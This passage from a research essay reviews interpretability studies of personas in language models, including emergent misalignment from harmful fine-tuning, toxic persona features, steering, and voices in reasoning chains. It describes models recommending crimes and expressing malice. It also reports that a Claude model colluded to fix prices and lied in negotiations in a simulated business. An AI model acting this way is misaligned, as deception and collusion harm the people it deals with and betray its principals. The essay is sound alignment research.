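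This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but the axis doesn't separate one persona from another. Between 4 and 19 directions account for 70% of the variation among hundreds of role vectors, so most roles must be combinations of the same few directions. Moving along any of these directions changes many characters at once. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers, so position on the axis alone doesn't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction captures the whole Assistant, some of which may be in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

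Other personas may depend on the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines whether a model, while acting as one persona, claims to have written text that it produced as another. The further a persona is from the Assistant in activation space, the less often the Assistant claims its text (a correlation of −0.88). When the judge is a distinctive persona, such as a pirate or a dragon, its claims depend on how surprising the text is to that persona compared with how surprising it is to the Assistant. Separate agents would not need the Assistant as a reference point. That reference point may not be fixed, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that it varies between languages.

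### The features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment allows a more demanding test, because researchers can check whether a persona found in the activations controls a change caused by training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models recommended crimes and expressed malice when asked unrelated questions.

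Wang and colleagues compared the activations of 2.1 million features in a sparse dictionary before and after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

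The other nine features make it hard to see this as a single villainous persona taking over. Many relate to sarcasm or fiction. The features are more similar to each other than random features are, but they have different effects. The toxic persona feature leads to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a satire feature does lead to factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

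In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated much of this with four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. They then steered models trained on good advice, using features whose descriptions seemed relevant.

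| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers with the strongest feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

As a control, they steered each of three models with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had also changed. These caused misalignment in 0.2% of answers or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. So disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the effect.

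The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation, so again there was no single evil persona. The features that best caused misalignment when turned on were not always the ones that best reduced it when turned off. Turning off the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not restore good behaviour across subjects. If each feature controlled one harmful subagent, turning it off should have removed the misalignment about as reliably as turning it on caused it.

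Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than create a new one. They found web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, and many of these pages were about villains and domination. Training on the pages did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content caused it in up to 10.8% of the model's answers. This result fits their suggestion, but the question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing could also explain it.

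#### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf ran identical responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. Since the responses were the same, any difference in the activations had to reflect how the model represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including programming, lay in largely overlapping subspaces.

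The experiments then changed this shared subspace in several ways:

| Change | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed instead | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at the highest dose in the planned range | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only about 36% of its misalignment. So the subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to develop, but other parts of the network may help to produce it afterwards. The subspace also overlaps with the assistant axis. When Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the experiment, misalignment still fell to zero, so the effect doesn't come from disrupting the Assistant in general.

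The same paper also contains evidence against a separable persona. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf then tried to remove the general tendency to behave badly while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, but this weakened the ability more than the tendency. Cutting out a villainous subagent would require separating the two. The test had limited statistical power, so it doesn't prove that they are inseparable.

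Editing the weights did no better. The persona accounted for 0.3% of the weight changes from fine-tuning, and subtracting that part didn't reduce misalignment. Another edit removed the persona's directions from the matrices that write to the activations, but the behaviour returned at the same steering strength as before, and about 97% of the persona's representation formed again in the cleared subspace. Nadaf tried only one way of translating the directions into weights, so a better edit may exist.

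A rival to the persona explanation is that training on bad data happens to change directions that serve the narrow task and also govern unrelated behaviour. The subspace existed before this training, which is some evidence against the rival account. But when Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models whose training presented the same code as educational. The persona selection model predicts more misalignment from the insecure-code models, as Betley and colleagues had found. Nadaf did find a small difference in the predicted direction in the first training step. Even if the persona account is correct, "reckless rather than cautious" may describe a general trait and not a character with goals.

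### Voices in a model's reasoning

Personas usually act one at a time, but some models seem to argue with themselves. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason well because they simulate a discussion between different perspectives. They connect the idea to Minsky's society of mind.

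Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models without reasoning training on 8,262 problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in the models' outputs: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. It then estimated how many perspectives each text contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, described its expertise, and assigned every word in the text to one of the perspectives.

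After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. Its perspectives also differed more from one another in personality, especially in agreeableness and neuroticism. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions.

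To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart. It doesn't show that the judge would recognise one person thinking aloud, because every debate had at least two speakers. The judge might count a second speaker when a mathematician working alone writes "Wait, that can't be right". Running it on the working notes of individual people would test for this mistake.

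#### Steering the conversation

Kim and colleagues then steered a smaller reasoning model with 8 billion weights, using a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" The model had to solve 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32.

| Steering strength | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but only about 4 percentage points more than random features of other kinds.

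Writing "Oh!" might just prompt a single reasoner to check its work, which would be a simpler explanation for the large improvement than a discussion between agents. When the feature was strengthened, the model checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle and also backtracked more. Kim and colleagues estimate that such strategies account for part of the gain. The wider range of personality features could similarly reflect more varied text.

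Training experiments make it more likely that the conversational style is useful. A model with 3 billion weights, rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, developed more self-questioning and conflict as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Kim and colleagues also gave some models dialogues before this training and gave others monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model given dialogues solved 38% of problems, and the one given monologues solved 28%. For Llama, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

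None of this shows that the voices correspond to separate parts of the weights, and Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated individuals or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. The same network produces every voice, with everything the other voices have written available as input. To find separate agents, one would have to identify components that are active whenever a particular voice, such as the sceptical checker, speaks. Ablating those components should then stop the checker from appearing across many problems without stopping the other voices.

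### Personas and the four requirements

The evidence is most mixed on the separability requirement. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a persona's traits without making the model incoherent, which they could not do with most components. But the directions overlap, and none of these experiments produced a double dissociation between two personas. Personas also use the same weights for language, arithmetic and facts about the world. They could share these weights and still be separate subagents if each also had its own components that pursued its goals. The studies found directions that select or describe a character, but they did not find components that plan on its behalf.

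A persona is easier to recognise as an agent while the whole network enacts it. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Behaviour like this could pass several tests of agency, but it is the behaviour of the entire network in a particular state. The toxic persona feature cannot negotiate or respond to an obstacle, just as the cheese vector cannot find its way through a maze. In this respect, two personas of one model resemble two subagents in Claude Code, which run the same weights under different instructions.

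It is also unclear how much personas differ in their goals, rather than just their style. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier on 145,090 posts and comments written by language models under assigned personas. The classifier identified the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for guessing, so the personas clearly affect what a model writes. But *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters built on the same model and found that they gave much the same core advice, while differing sharply in tone and humour and somewhat in which facts they thought worth mentioning. This looks more like one adviser speaking in different styles than several separate advisers. A better test would give two personas conflicting goals, block the usual way of achieving each goal, and check whether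 each persona finds another way.

For recombination, the natural rule is a weighted average:

P(next word) = Σ P(persona | text so far) × P(next word | persona, text so far)

As the text goes on, Bayes' rule moves the weights towards the personas that best predicted it, so a single persona will often end up with nearly all the weight. This would explain why personas usually seem to act one at a time. A weighted average differs from the logarithmic pool behind the Waluigi theorem, in which every member affects every word. None of these studies tested whether the average reproduces a model's probabilities. The average also leaves out whatever sets the weights and the model's ability to continue a data file that has no character in it. Steering is also hard to explain this way, because researchers can add several persona vectors together and get a blend, whereas a weighted average only makes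 the model more likely to sound like one persona or another.

The division into personas isn't unique either. Lu and colleagues developed their list of 275 roles with a language model, and when they used 240 traits instead, they got another usable map of the same activations. Even the roles gave different second and third directions in different models. The average in the formula can also be split in more than one way. If a model agrees to a request 60% of the time, it could be an equal mixture of two personas that agree 90% and 30% of the time, or 70% and 50%. Following the same personas across many conversations would rule out some of these mixtures, but it wouldn't determine whether a cheerful Assistant and a solemn one are two personas or one persona in two moods.
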